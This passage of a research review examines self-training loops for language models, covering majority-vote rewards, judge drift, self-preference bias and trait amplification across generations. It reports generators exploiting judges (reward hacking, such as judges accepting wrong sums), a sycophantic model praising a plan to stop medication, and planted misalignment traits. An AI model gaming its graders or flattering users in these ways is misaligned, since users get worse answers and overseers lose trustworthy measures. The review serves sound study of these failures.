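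He et al. looked for training settings that would avoid collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, divergence penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset.

Four other rewards were based on the model's confidence in the text it writes. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the total. Two rewards for low entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a reward that favours sharply peaked probabilities for each token.

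The number of training problems had a much clearer effect than the settings. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. The result held in three repeated runs with 32 problems and three with 512. They think training on a few problems changes the model only locally, and they found that the model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the votes soon become unanimous and the updates stop, which could be true alongside He and colleagues' explanation.

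A model's initial knowledge also affects how long it can train on its own votes before failing. He and colleagues tracked how often the self-assigned reward agreed with the true one on DAPO. Agreement collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model of similar size already trained on outputs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Among seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also gained more from training on true answers.

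He and colleagues present evidence that tuning the training settings only delays collapse in the base models they tried. Their conclusion that collapse is inevitable goes further than their results, since the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse in the run they report.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

The early rise is harder to interpret than the later fall. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and trained it on its own votes. After 100 steps none of the labels were correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The improvement must have come from something other than learning the right answers to the training problems.

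*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues (2025) found large gains for the Qwen2.5-Math family even from rewards that were random, incorrect, or based only on format. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

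This is a serious problem for the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A match between votes and true answers is weak evidence that the votes were good if random rewards would have produced most of the same gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on MATH-500 and added a reward for agreeing with the majority only when the majority was wrong. Both this reward and a random one clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely improved or declined.

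There are several explanations for the gains:

- **Contamination.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Clipping.** The limit that GRPO places on each update, known as clipping, may strengthen habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.
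- **Format.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that the standard prompt template lowers the base model's initial score, so part of the gain may come from recovering from a poor prompt.

Contamination is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Final accuracy was very different when the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt can bring out a useful behaviour, which some random updates will then happen to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

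The confound is smaller on newer tests. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, one of the three tests that Shafayat and colleagues average. A run with random rewards in their setup would show how much of the doubling came from the votes.

However, gains from training on random rewards can't easily explain the collapse. The run with permanent labels used the same model and problems and stayed stable, so the difference between the two runs comes from updating the votes.

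### R-Zero and questions the model writes itself

Voting replaces the answer key, but training still requires questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the questions too. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn while the other stayed frozen.

The Challenger earns the most for questions that split the Solver's vote. If a share $\hat p$ of the Solver's ten answers agrees with the most common one, the question earns

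$$1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. A question on which five answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the procedure keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these by GRPO, with its own majority answers as the labels.

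The filter should prevent the end state that Shafayat and colleagues saw. If the Solver gave the same answer to everything, all ten answers would agree and the procedure would discard every question. But it also selects questions on which the vote is uncertain. VentureBeat reported that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and that this share fell as the questions got harder. The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

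| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The later declines are better evidence of saturation than of collapse, because they are only about 2 points and every model finished well above where it started. Two of the seven benchmarks are also the small AIME tests, and the middle model improved again in its last round. Huang and colleagues do describe the declines as a collapse that larger models delay, because the smallest model peaked in round one and the largest in round three. The *R-Zero* project page reports scores of 53.39, 53.84 and 54.69 for an 8-billion-parameter model, which was still improving when its published run ended after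 three rounds.

### Six methods over 15 rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base while testing a rule for when to stop training. Their most detailed results come from a plain loop with no selection of questions and no adjustments to the reward. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems:

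| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After its peak, the model collapsed gradually over 11 rounds. Pass@1 fell by 14 points, pass@8 by almost 20, and the number of distinct correct solutions by nearly half.

The loss of variety resembles the ten-question example, but the fall in pass@1 does not. Sharpening towards the most common answers alone would have kept pass@1 steady and lowered pass@8 to the same level. Instead, the two were still almost 27 points apart at the end. The model had become less accurate without settling on one answer to each problem.

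It would be a mistake to blame the model's votes for this collapse. Wang and colleagues introduce the run as R-Zero, but they list R-Zero separately in their results, and their implementation notes describe the plain loop as one that compares answers with the true ones. It therefore belongs with the evidence that a loop can get worse under a correct grader. R-Zero itself held up much better:

| Method | Best accuracy | Best round | Accuracy in round 15 | Fall (points) |
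|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 42.99% | 4 | 28.93% | 14.1 |
| SPIN | 47.55% | 7 | 37.41% | 10.1 |
| STaR | 45.43% | 9 | 36.37% | 9.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27% | 9 | 41.58% | 6.7 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91% | 8 | 45.47% | 4.4 |
| R-Zero | 48.74% | 9 | 44.32% | 4.4 |

SPIN trains on preference pairs from self-play, Absolute Zero has a model write coding tasks and checks the answers by running programs, and R-Diverse adds measures to R-Zero that keep the questions varied. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined under all six methods. It declined least under the two designed around majority votes, though one would expect the opposite if wrong votes were the main cause. The methods also differ in where their questions come from and how they filter them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

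Wang and colleagues extended the methods to 15 rounds in a way that makes the comparison harder to interpret. They used each method's official code where they could, but gave every method the same base model, number of samples, answer checker and tests. In their own loop, that checker compares answers with the majority vote, so it is unclear whether STaR kept the answer key it normally uses. R-Zero peaked in round nine here but in round three in the original experiments, so the timing of a peak seems to depend on the setup. Taking the best of 15 scores as the peak also slightly inflates the fall measured from it, which matters more for a fall of 4 points than for one of 14.

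Wang and colleagues are also inconsistent about how strictly they matched answers. They say the long run counted an answer only if it matched the true one exactly, but they write in their implementation notes that a program first converted fractions and mathematical notation to a standard form. The choice of method could make a large difference to the scores. In the paper's main comparison, untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scores 67.96% on MATH, 25 points above the plain loop's peak. Part of that gap may arise because the long run sampled its answers with some randomness, while the main comparison took the most probable token at each step. If exact matching accounts for the rest, some of the later decline could come from changes in how the model writes its answers.

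Scores showed a similar rise and fall when the model was Llama instead of Qwen, and when the task was programming instead of mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 45.16% in round five to 37.84% in round 15 on MATH, and Qwen3-4B fell from 59.10% in round six to 51.70% on a set of basic Python problems.

### Loops that were still holding up

Some training loops without answer keys did not collapse during the rounds tested. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no outside data to train models that handle images and text. When its developers extended a three-round run by two rounds, average accuracy kept rising and reached 56.6%. This fifth-round gain doesn't rule out a later decline, because R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model was also still ahead of its starting point after its fourth round.

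*RemoteZero* (2026) ran six rounds of label-free training for geospatial reasoning. Test accuracy rose from 63.19% after the first round to 71.29% after the sixth, but the gains levelled off towards the end. In a further experiment, the training data doubled with each new version of the model and accuracy kept improving, which suggests that the plateau came from a limited supply of questions. It also shows that more data can help when the reward remains informative. In the vote training that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, a larger set of problems made collapse more likely.

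The order of the questions may affect whether the labels get better or worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model that started with a small amount of labelled data labelled easy questions first and then harder ones. Over three rounds its labels became more accurate, while R-Zero's became less accurate as its questions got harder. Both loops increased the difficulty, but R-Zero chose questions on which the model gave conflicting answers.

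He and colleagues also replaced the vote with a written check, in which the model judged whether each of its own solutions was correct. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the generator began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and stabilised above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, and no fixed answer can pass a competent check on every puzzle, because the numbers and target change. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model failed to learn with one of the two prompt wordings they tried, while the version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

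## Tests of whether the judge drifts

In the Countdown run, the judge's accuracy fell around step 200 and then recovered. The generator was also changing, so the dip may have come from answers that were harder to judge, a change in the judge, or both. Discussions of judge drift often conflate three failures that need different measurements.

The judge may be as good as before while the answers become harder to tell apart. Its score on a fixed set of answers with known verdicts would then stay the same, but its score on the generator's newest answers would fall. Freezing the judge, as Zhou did, isolates this effect.

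The judge may come to favour its own style or mistakes. To test for this, researchers can show it the same pairs of answers after each round, where each pair has one answer by the judge and one from another source, both of known quality. The judge is biased if it picks its own answers more often than their quality warrants, and the bias is growing if it does so more often after each round.

The judge may also give nearly all answers the same score. This may not show up in its accuracy, because its few remaining preferences could still be correct. Measuring how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt, and how many comparisons end in a tie, can reveal the problem.

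### When the answers change and the judge doesn't

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with rewards from frozen judges. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. Wang counted a solution as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of correct solutions passed before training. These are the results for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 judges:

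| Judge's parameters | Test accuracy, start and step 150 | Test answers accepted, start and step 150 | Wrong answers accepted in training, start and steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61%, 43% | 78%, 99% | 56%, 98% |
| 3 billion | 61%, 59% | 69%, 90% | 36%, 78% |
| 7 billion | 61%, 61% | 66%, 78% | 22%, 54% |

The smallest judge comes closest to a self-judging loop, since it is the same size as the generator and from the same family. By the end it accepted almost every wrong answer. The larger judges accepted fewer, but even the 7-billion-parameter one came to accept over half. In one solution it accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

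The same training raised this generator's accuracy by 5.4 points when true answers were the reward, so the generator could have improved more than it did with the judges' rewards. A smaller generator, with half a billion parameters, made no detectable gain under either kind of reward, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is little evidence about those judges.

A judge's rate of false acceptances can also rise while the model makes real progress. In an *RLSR* experiment on simple integrals, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model graded its own solutions and kept improving, although the share of wrong solutions it accepted slowly rose. That share rose mainly because the number of wrong solutions it rejected fell.

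Suppose 46 of 100 solutions are wrong and the judge misses 6 of them. If training removes 30 of the 40 errors it catches, the judge now misses 6 of the remaining 16. Its false acceptance rate rises from 13% to 38%, even though it has made no new mistakes.

*J-Zero* compares a frozen judge with an updated one over more rounds. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers froze it, the generator matched the full method for about three rounds and then levelled off. When they kept updating it, the generator was still improving after ten rounds and finished 1.7 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones.

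*J-Zero* attributes the plateau to the generator reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. That seems plausible, but updating the judge also adds new preference data, which could help in other ways. Measuring the frozen judge's accuracy on answers from each round would show whether this explanation is right.

### Whether models favour their own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to judge summaries of news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. The models saw every pair in both orders because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

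For every pair of models, each model's confidence that its own summaries were better than the other's was averaged over the two orders, and the two averages added up to more than 1. At least one model in each pair must therefore be overrating itself, because if GPT-4's summaries deserve to win 60% of comparisons with GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5's deserve to win only 40%.

GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

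Panickssery and colleagues think recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. They also labelled the summaries with the wrong authors. This reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two sets of articles. It made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a self-judging loop, because the model usually writes both answers in a preference pair. Recognising its own work therefore gives it no reason to prefer one over the other. If it overrated everything it wrote, both scores would rise and the winner would stay the same. The bias would matter if the judge favoured the answer more typical of its style, because training would then make that style more common. The summary experiment didn't test whether the judge does this.

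Summaries also have no agreed measure of quality, so researchers can't rule out that a model prefers its own because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. The paper tested for bias only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

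On these questions, when Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters preferred its own mathematical solution, that solution was the right one 96.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour their own answers for good reason. But a strong model would score well on this measure even if it always chose its own answer. For example, if its answer were the right one on 95 of 100 such questions, it would score 95%.

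When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models did this more often than weaker ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

This needn't be favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong will often make the same mistake when checking, and would then reject the right answer even if another model had written the wrong one. Strong models also tend to fail on harder problems, which are harder to judge. Showing the judge the same mistake in another model's words would help to separate favouritism from ordinary error. Letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced the effect, and models trained to reason at length showed it least, which suggests that many of the bad verdicts were ordinary errors. Either explanation is a problem for a training loop, because the judge is least reliable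 on the questions where the generator most needs correcting.

### Self-bias that grows with revision

A model's ratings of its own work can also become more inflated as it revises that work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-bias as the average score a model gives its output minus the score the output deserves. In the paper's largest test, six models translated 100 sentences per language into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation and then wrote a revision. Each minor error took 1 point off the score and each major error took off 5, down to a minimum of −25. The model repeated this process ten times, keeping a revision only if it scored higher than the version before.

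An automatic comparison with human translations served as the true score. One graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from each model, as they stood before the first revision and after the last. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations didn't measurably improve. In one sentence, GPT-4 had mistranslated "four-month-old mice" as "four rats". After two revisions that changed little except the wording, GPT-4 raised its own score for the sentence from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

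Much of the growth in the bias could come from the rule for keeping revisions. Suppose all the revisions are exactly as good as the original, and each score is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 too low. The judge has no bias on average, but after ten attempts the surviving version almost certainly has a score 3 points too high, because the rule selects for overestimates. The rule doesn't explain the initial bias of 8 points or more, but general leniency would be enough to explain it. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as a tendency of models to favour their own output, but they would have to compare how the same models score other translations to establish that.

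A training loop that keeps the highest-rated answers makes the same kind of selection, so the ratings of its training data should be inflated even if the judge never changes. Xu and colleagues found less self-bias in larger models and when the feedback came from an accurate outside source.

### Essays that improved only in the judge's ratings

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, collected human ratings of every version of an essay as a language model revised it. They used 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave written feedback and marks out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author used these to revise the essay. Five revisions produced six versions of each essay, including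 the original. Three people rated each version using the same marking guide, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human marks fell for the last version. The judge and the human raters agreed about improvements in grammar and punctuation. The human raters saw no further improvement in depth, detail and style after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse in these areas.

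Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate each version separately, without the earlier drafts and feedback. These ratings stayed close to the human ones, so the model could still assess the essays, and something about the conversation had distorted its other ratings.

Pan and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the author and the judge could see. The judge's marks diverged from human ratings when both roles saw one earlier draft, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw three and the other saw one, the gap between the marks and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the marking guide in the same way. With only 23 essays in each condition, though, the test could easily have missed a real gap. The inflation was milder with GPT-4, and human raters also found that its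 later essays improved.

The experiment didn't update the model's weights, so it can't show that training alters a judge or that errors pass from one round to the next through the weights. It does show that using one model as both author and judge can inflate ratings without any training, so inflated ratings in a loop aren't enough to show that training has damaged the judge. The usual self-judging loop grades an answer without showing the judge earlier drafts, and GPT-3.5's ratings stayed close to people's under that condition. The results apply more directly to loops that revise answers in a shared conversation and then train on the versions the judge rates highest.

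### The same test before and after training

Few studies score a judge on the same labelled answers after every round. Silva and colleagues note that researchers rarely scrutinise models' judgements, though they use them widely. Studies in the self-rewarding family found small and uneven changes in the judge. Outside that family, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* is one of the few studies that run this test. Its judge trains on its own written reasoning, and no generator is learning to exploit it.

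*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the loop produced them. In some pairs, an answer from the model trained to solve problems should beat one from the model trained to write them. In others, an answer assembled from smaller subtasks should beat a single attempt. In every round, the researchers checked these rankings by asking Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, which answer was better.

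Claude's agreement with the solver-over-writer labels fell from 87.9% at first to about 66% by the end. Its agreement with the subtask labels rose from 21.1% in the first round to between 70% and 80% in later ones. Claude judged most of the subtask labels in the first three rounds to be backwards, which a benchmark score for the judge wouldn't have revealed.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested a judge that shared all its weights with the generator, so each training update changed both. It tested the judge only before and after training. A small Gemma 4 model was trained to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The comparisons supplied the reward.

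The fixed test had 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. On the 6,433 pairs that the judge could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after, so it didn't drift on this measure. But the share of all pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because more of its verdicts changed with the order of the arguments.

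Based on the published figures, about 3,500 pairs had a clear verdict before training but not after. The judge had been right on roughly 71% of them, which is lower than its 82% on the other pairs but far better than guessing. The judge therefore lost useful verdicts while remaining accurate where it still gave clear ones. A study that reports only accuracy could easily miss this loss.

When people had only a slight preference, the same judge was right on just 55% of the pairs it decided. If a generator's answers become more alike over the rounds, more of the comparisons will be this close, and the judge's accuracy could fall even if the judge hasn't changed.

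The rewards also depended on style. They rose more with words such as "must" and "should" than with any other feature that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured, and the model began using these words much more often. On a separate test of matching fables to their morals, the model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This is evidence that a self-judging model can learn a style of arguing without improving its judgement. It is unknown whether the judge's preference for that style grew during training.

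Scores can bunch together in other ways. The meta-rewarding judge's scores moved towards the top of its five-point scale, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes temporary bunching in a model that generates pictures of people wearing chosen clothes. Its judge marked each checklist item as passed or failed. The share of failed items dropped from 14% early in training to 3% when the reward peaked at step 40, so the judge had little basis for telling good pictures from better ones. The model then deteriorated, and the share rose to 19%.

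*When Rubrics Fail* takes this as evidence that the judge's verdicts on pictures of similar quality changed during training. The pictures were also changing, so this doesn't separate a change in the judge from a change in the pictures.

### A simulation with 4,096 possible answers

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a loop small enough to calculate every quantity of interest exactly. The loop illustrates how drift could work, but it isn't evidence about large models because it contains no language or prompts. An "answer" is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, giving 4,096 possible answers, each with a fixed quality hidden from the judge. The generator and the judge are two small neural networks. The judge starts with a partly correct ranking of the answers and keeps training on what the generator produces.

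In five runs, true quality jumped in the first round and then hardly moved. By the third round the generator was producing nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's agreement with true quality fell, but the average score it gave the generator kept rising. Sarr compared this with other ways of handling the judge:

| Judge | Final quality | Final correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
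| Updated along with the generator | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Updated one tenth as often | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Sarr blames the stall on a combination of judge drift and the generator's loss of variety. The frozen judge complicates this explanation, because it didn't drift and the generator still ended up no better. The frozen judge also ranked sequences slightly more accurately than the slowly updated judge, yet the slowly updated judge led to much higher quality. One possible reason is that the correlation used to measure ranking accuracy covers all 4,096 sequences, while the loop depends only on the ones the generator is likely to produce.

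Some of the benefit of slower updates may come simply from avoiding unlucky runs. One of the five original runs got stuck at a much lower quality and pulled down the average. Using several judges prevented such failures without raising the quality that good runs reached, and that alone accounts for about half of the improvement from slower updates.

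## Experiments that follow an error or trait through successive models

A small bias in one model could grow, shrink or stay about the same in models trained on its output. To test this more directly than with benchmark scores, researchers can plant a known habit in a model, train a second model on the first one's output and a third on the second's, and measure the habit in each. Benchmark scores can't isolate the change because they combine many errors into one number.

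Errors can compound through accumulation, where each round adds a new error, or amplification, where each round enlarges an old one. If every round introduces a different error that affects another 2% of answers, the total rises from 2% to 4% to 6% over three rounds, though no single error has grown. If a single error affects 2% of answers after the first round and then doubles each round, the total rises from 2% to 4% to 8%. The totals are the same after two rounds, so telling accumulation from amplification requires following individual errors.

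### Seven planted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether iterative finetuning amplifies seven traits: a mystical tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and misalignment (here, reckless financial advice). "Idempotent" in the title describes an operation that changes nothing further when repeated.

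They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait and had it answer open-ended questions about everyday problems. They then trained the original model, which lacked the trait, on those answers, and the resulting model wrote the answers for the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each model's replies to 12 test prompts for strength of the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score in round four or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

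Most traits held steady or faded, but the lucky trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data generally preserved a trait without strengthening it, and in some runs a trait lasted 20 rounds.

The results were similar when the models wrote free-form documents from neutral opening lines, which imitated training on web text at a small scale. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

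Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the question-answering runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure understates how robust amplification is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, the difference between a faint trait and a strong one was two training examples. With the first model unchanged, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs, which is too often to attribute to chance.

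As a trait grew through successive models, the writing usually got worse. The lucky model ended up writing rows of emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Sycophantic models were a more worrying exception because they stayed superficially fluent while praising plans such as stopping medication.

### Preference training that made traits grow

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In each preference pair, they marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, without using a judge to compare them. The design represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the latest version.

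When each round continued training the previous round's model, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. In the early rounds, trait scores were close to the original model's, so the loop enlarged a difference that the test could hardly detect. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter.

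When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and stopped after the second round.

A simplified calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the first model with the trait is 1 unit away from the original, and each round of DPO pushes the model in training by half the distance between the preferred and rejected answers. The model's distance from the original then grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38 if each round continues from the latest model, but shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13 if each round restarts from the original. With restarts, the distance could still grow if each push were larger than the distance between the answers, which may be why only the heaviest training produced any growth.

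Growth was reliable only when the preference pointed the same way in every round and the model kept the effects of earlier rounds. Carrying the parameters forward without preference pairs was not enough. Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when a model kept training on its own documents without restarting. When models imitated earlier answers, hopelessness recurred about as often with restarts as without them.

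These results seriously challenge the claim that errors must compound whenever a model trains on its own output. They are less informative about whether new errors accumulate, because a test for one planted trait can't detect them. The experiments also used small datasets and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so larger training runs might give different results.

### A trait that fades from view

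A trait can fade from a model's answers faster than it disappears from the model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to prefer owls. Each copy then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed any output containing words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers and generated the next set, and the process repeated for ten rounds. Earlier work had shown that a preference can pass through such data once, an effect known as subliminal learning.

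When asked to choose an animal, the first models always named an owl. Their successors named one 55.6% of the time after one round and 21.1% after ten. The untrained model never did in 300 answers. Much of the drop came in the first round, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction typical of the owl-trained models. After ten rounds, the shift was still about 57% of its original size. When they removed the default instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-round models stopped naming owls, but part of the shift remained. Adding the tenth-round models' own shift to an untrained model made it name owls in about 19% of answers, even without the default instruction.

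A score of zero on a behavioural test therefore doesn't prove that a trait is gone. The decay rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains for how much of their data passed the filter. They also restarted from the original model every time. They suggest testing whether a nearly invisible trait can recover under preference training without restarts.

### Model collapse and the case for keeping real data

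Even without a planted trait, repeated copying can change what a model already does. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare material and become less varied. This is known as model collapse, a term that does not cover every fall in benchmark scores.

Sampling alone can cause some of the loss. If a phrase appears in one text out of a thousand, a new sample of a thousand texts will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase may stop producing it, and later models then have no examples to relearn it from.

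Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that mixing real data with the synthetic data can prevent collapse. The real data keeps supplying the rare material that copying loses. This may limit how far the original result applies, since developers can keep human text when they add text from models.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already derived a limit on how much bias can grow when people keep adding data. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and training on any dataset changes its average bias by at most $\delta$. If that error doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total change in bias is at most

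$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of human and model examples, the limit is $2\delta$. With nine model examples for every human one, it is $10\delta$. The limit disappears when $m$ is zero, as it is in a loop that adds no human judgements after its first stage.

### Ten rounds of copying in three languages

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used the theory of iterated learning to try to explain which parts of language would change under repeated copying. In this theory, each learner picks up a language from someone who learned it the same way, so a weak tendency shared by all learners can become a strong pattern in the language.

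Suppose every learner leans towards regular verbs, as if they had already heard "wringed" twice. Each learner then hears ten past tenses from the previous one, adds the two imagined examples, and uses "wrung" and "wringed" in proportion to the totals. If the first teacher says "wringed" 40% of the time, the next three learners will say it 50%, 58% and 65% of the time on average, and the tenth will say it 90% of the time. With 100 examples per learner, the tenth would say it only 51% of the time, because the two imagined examples would make up a smaller share of the total.

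Simulations show the same effect. In one described in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik passed the meanings of words for quantities through 300 rounds of small neural networks. The meanings began at random and gradually took on a pattern that was easier for individual networks to learn.

According to the theory, ease of learning alone doesn't produce a useful language. A language with one word for everything is very easy to learn, but nobody can communicate much with it. The need to be understood favours compositional structure, in which speakers build complex meanings systematically from simpler parts.

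Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. One version of the experiment kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored highest. That model scored passages on whether it could answer questions from them, whether their claims were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

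The structure score below measures how closely similarity in meaning matches similarity in grammatical form. COGS is a separate test in which the model translates new sentences into logical formulas. These are the results for Llama 2:

| | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
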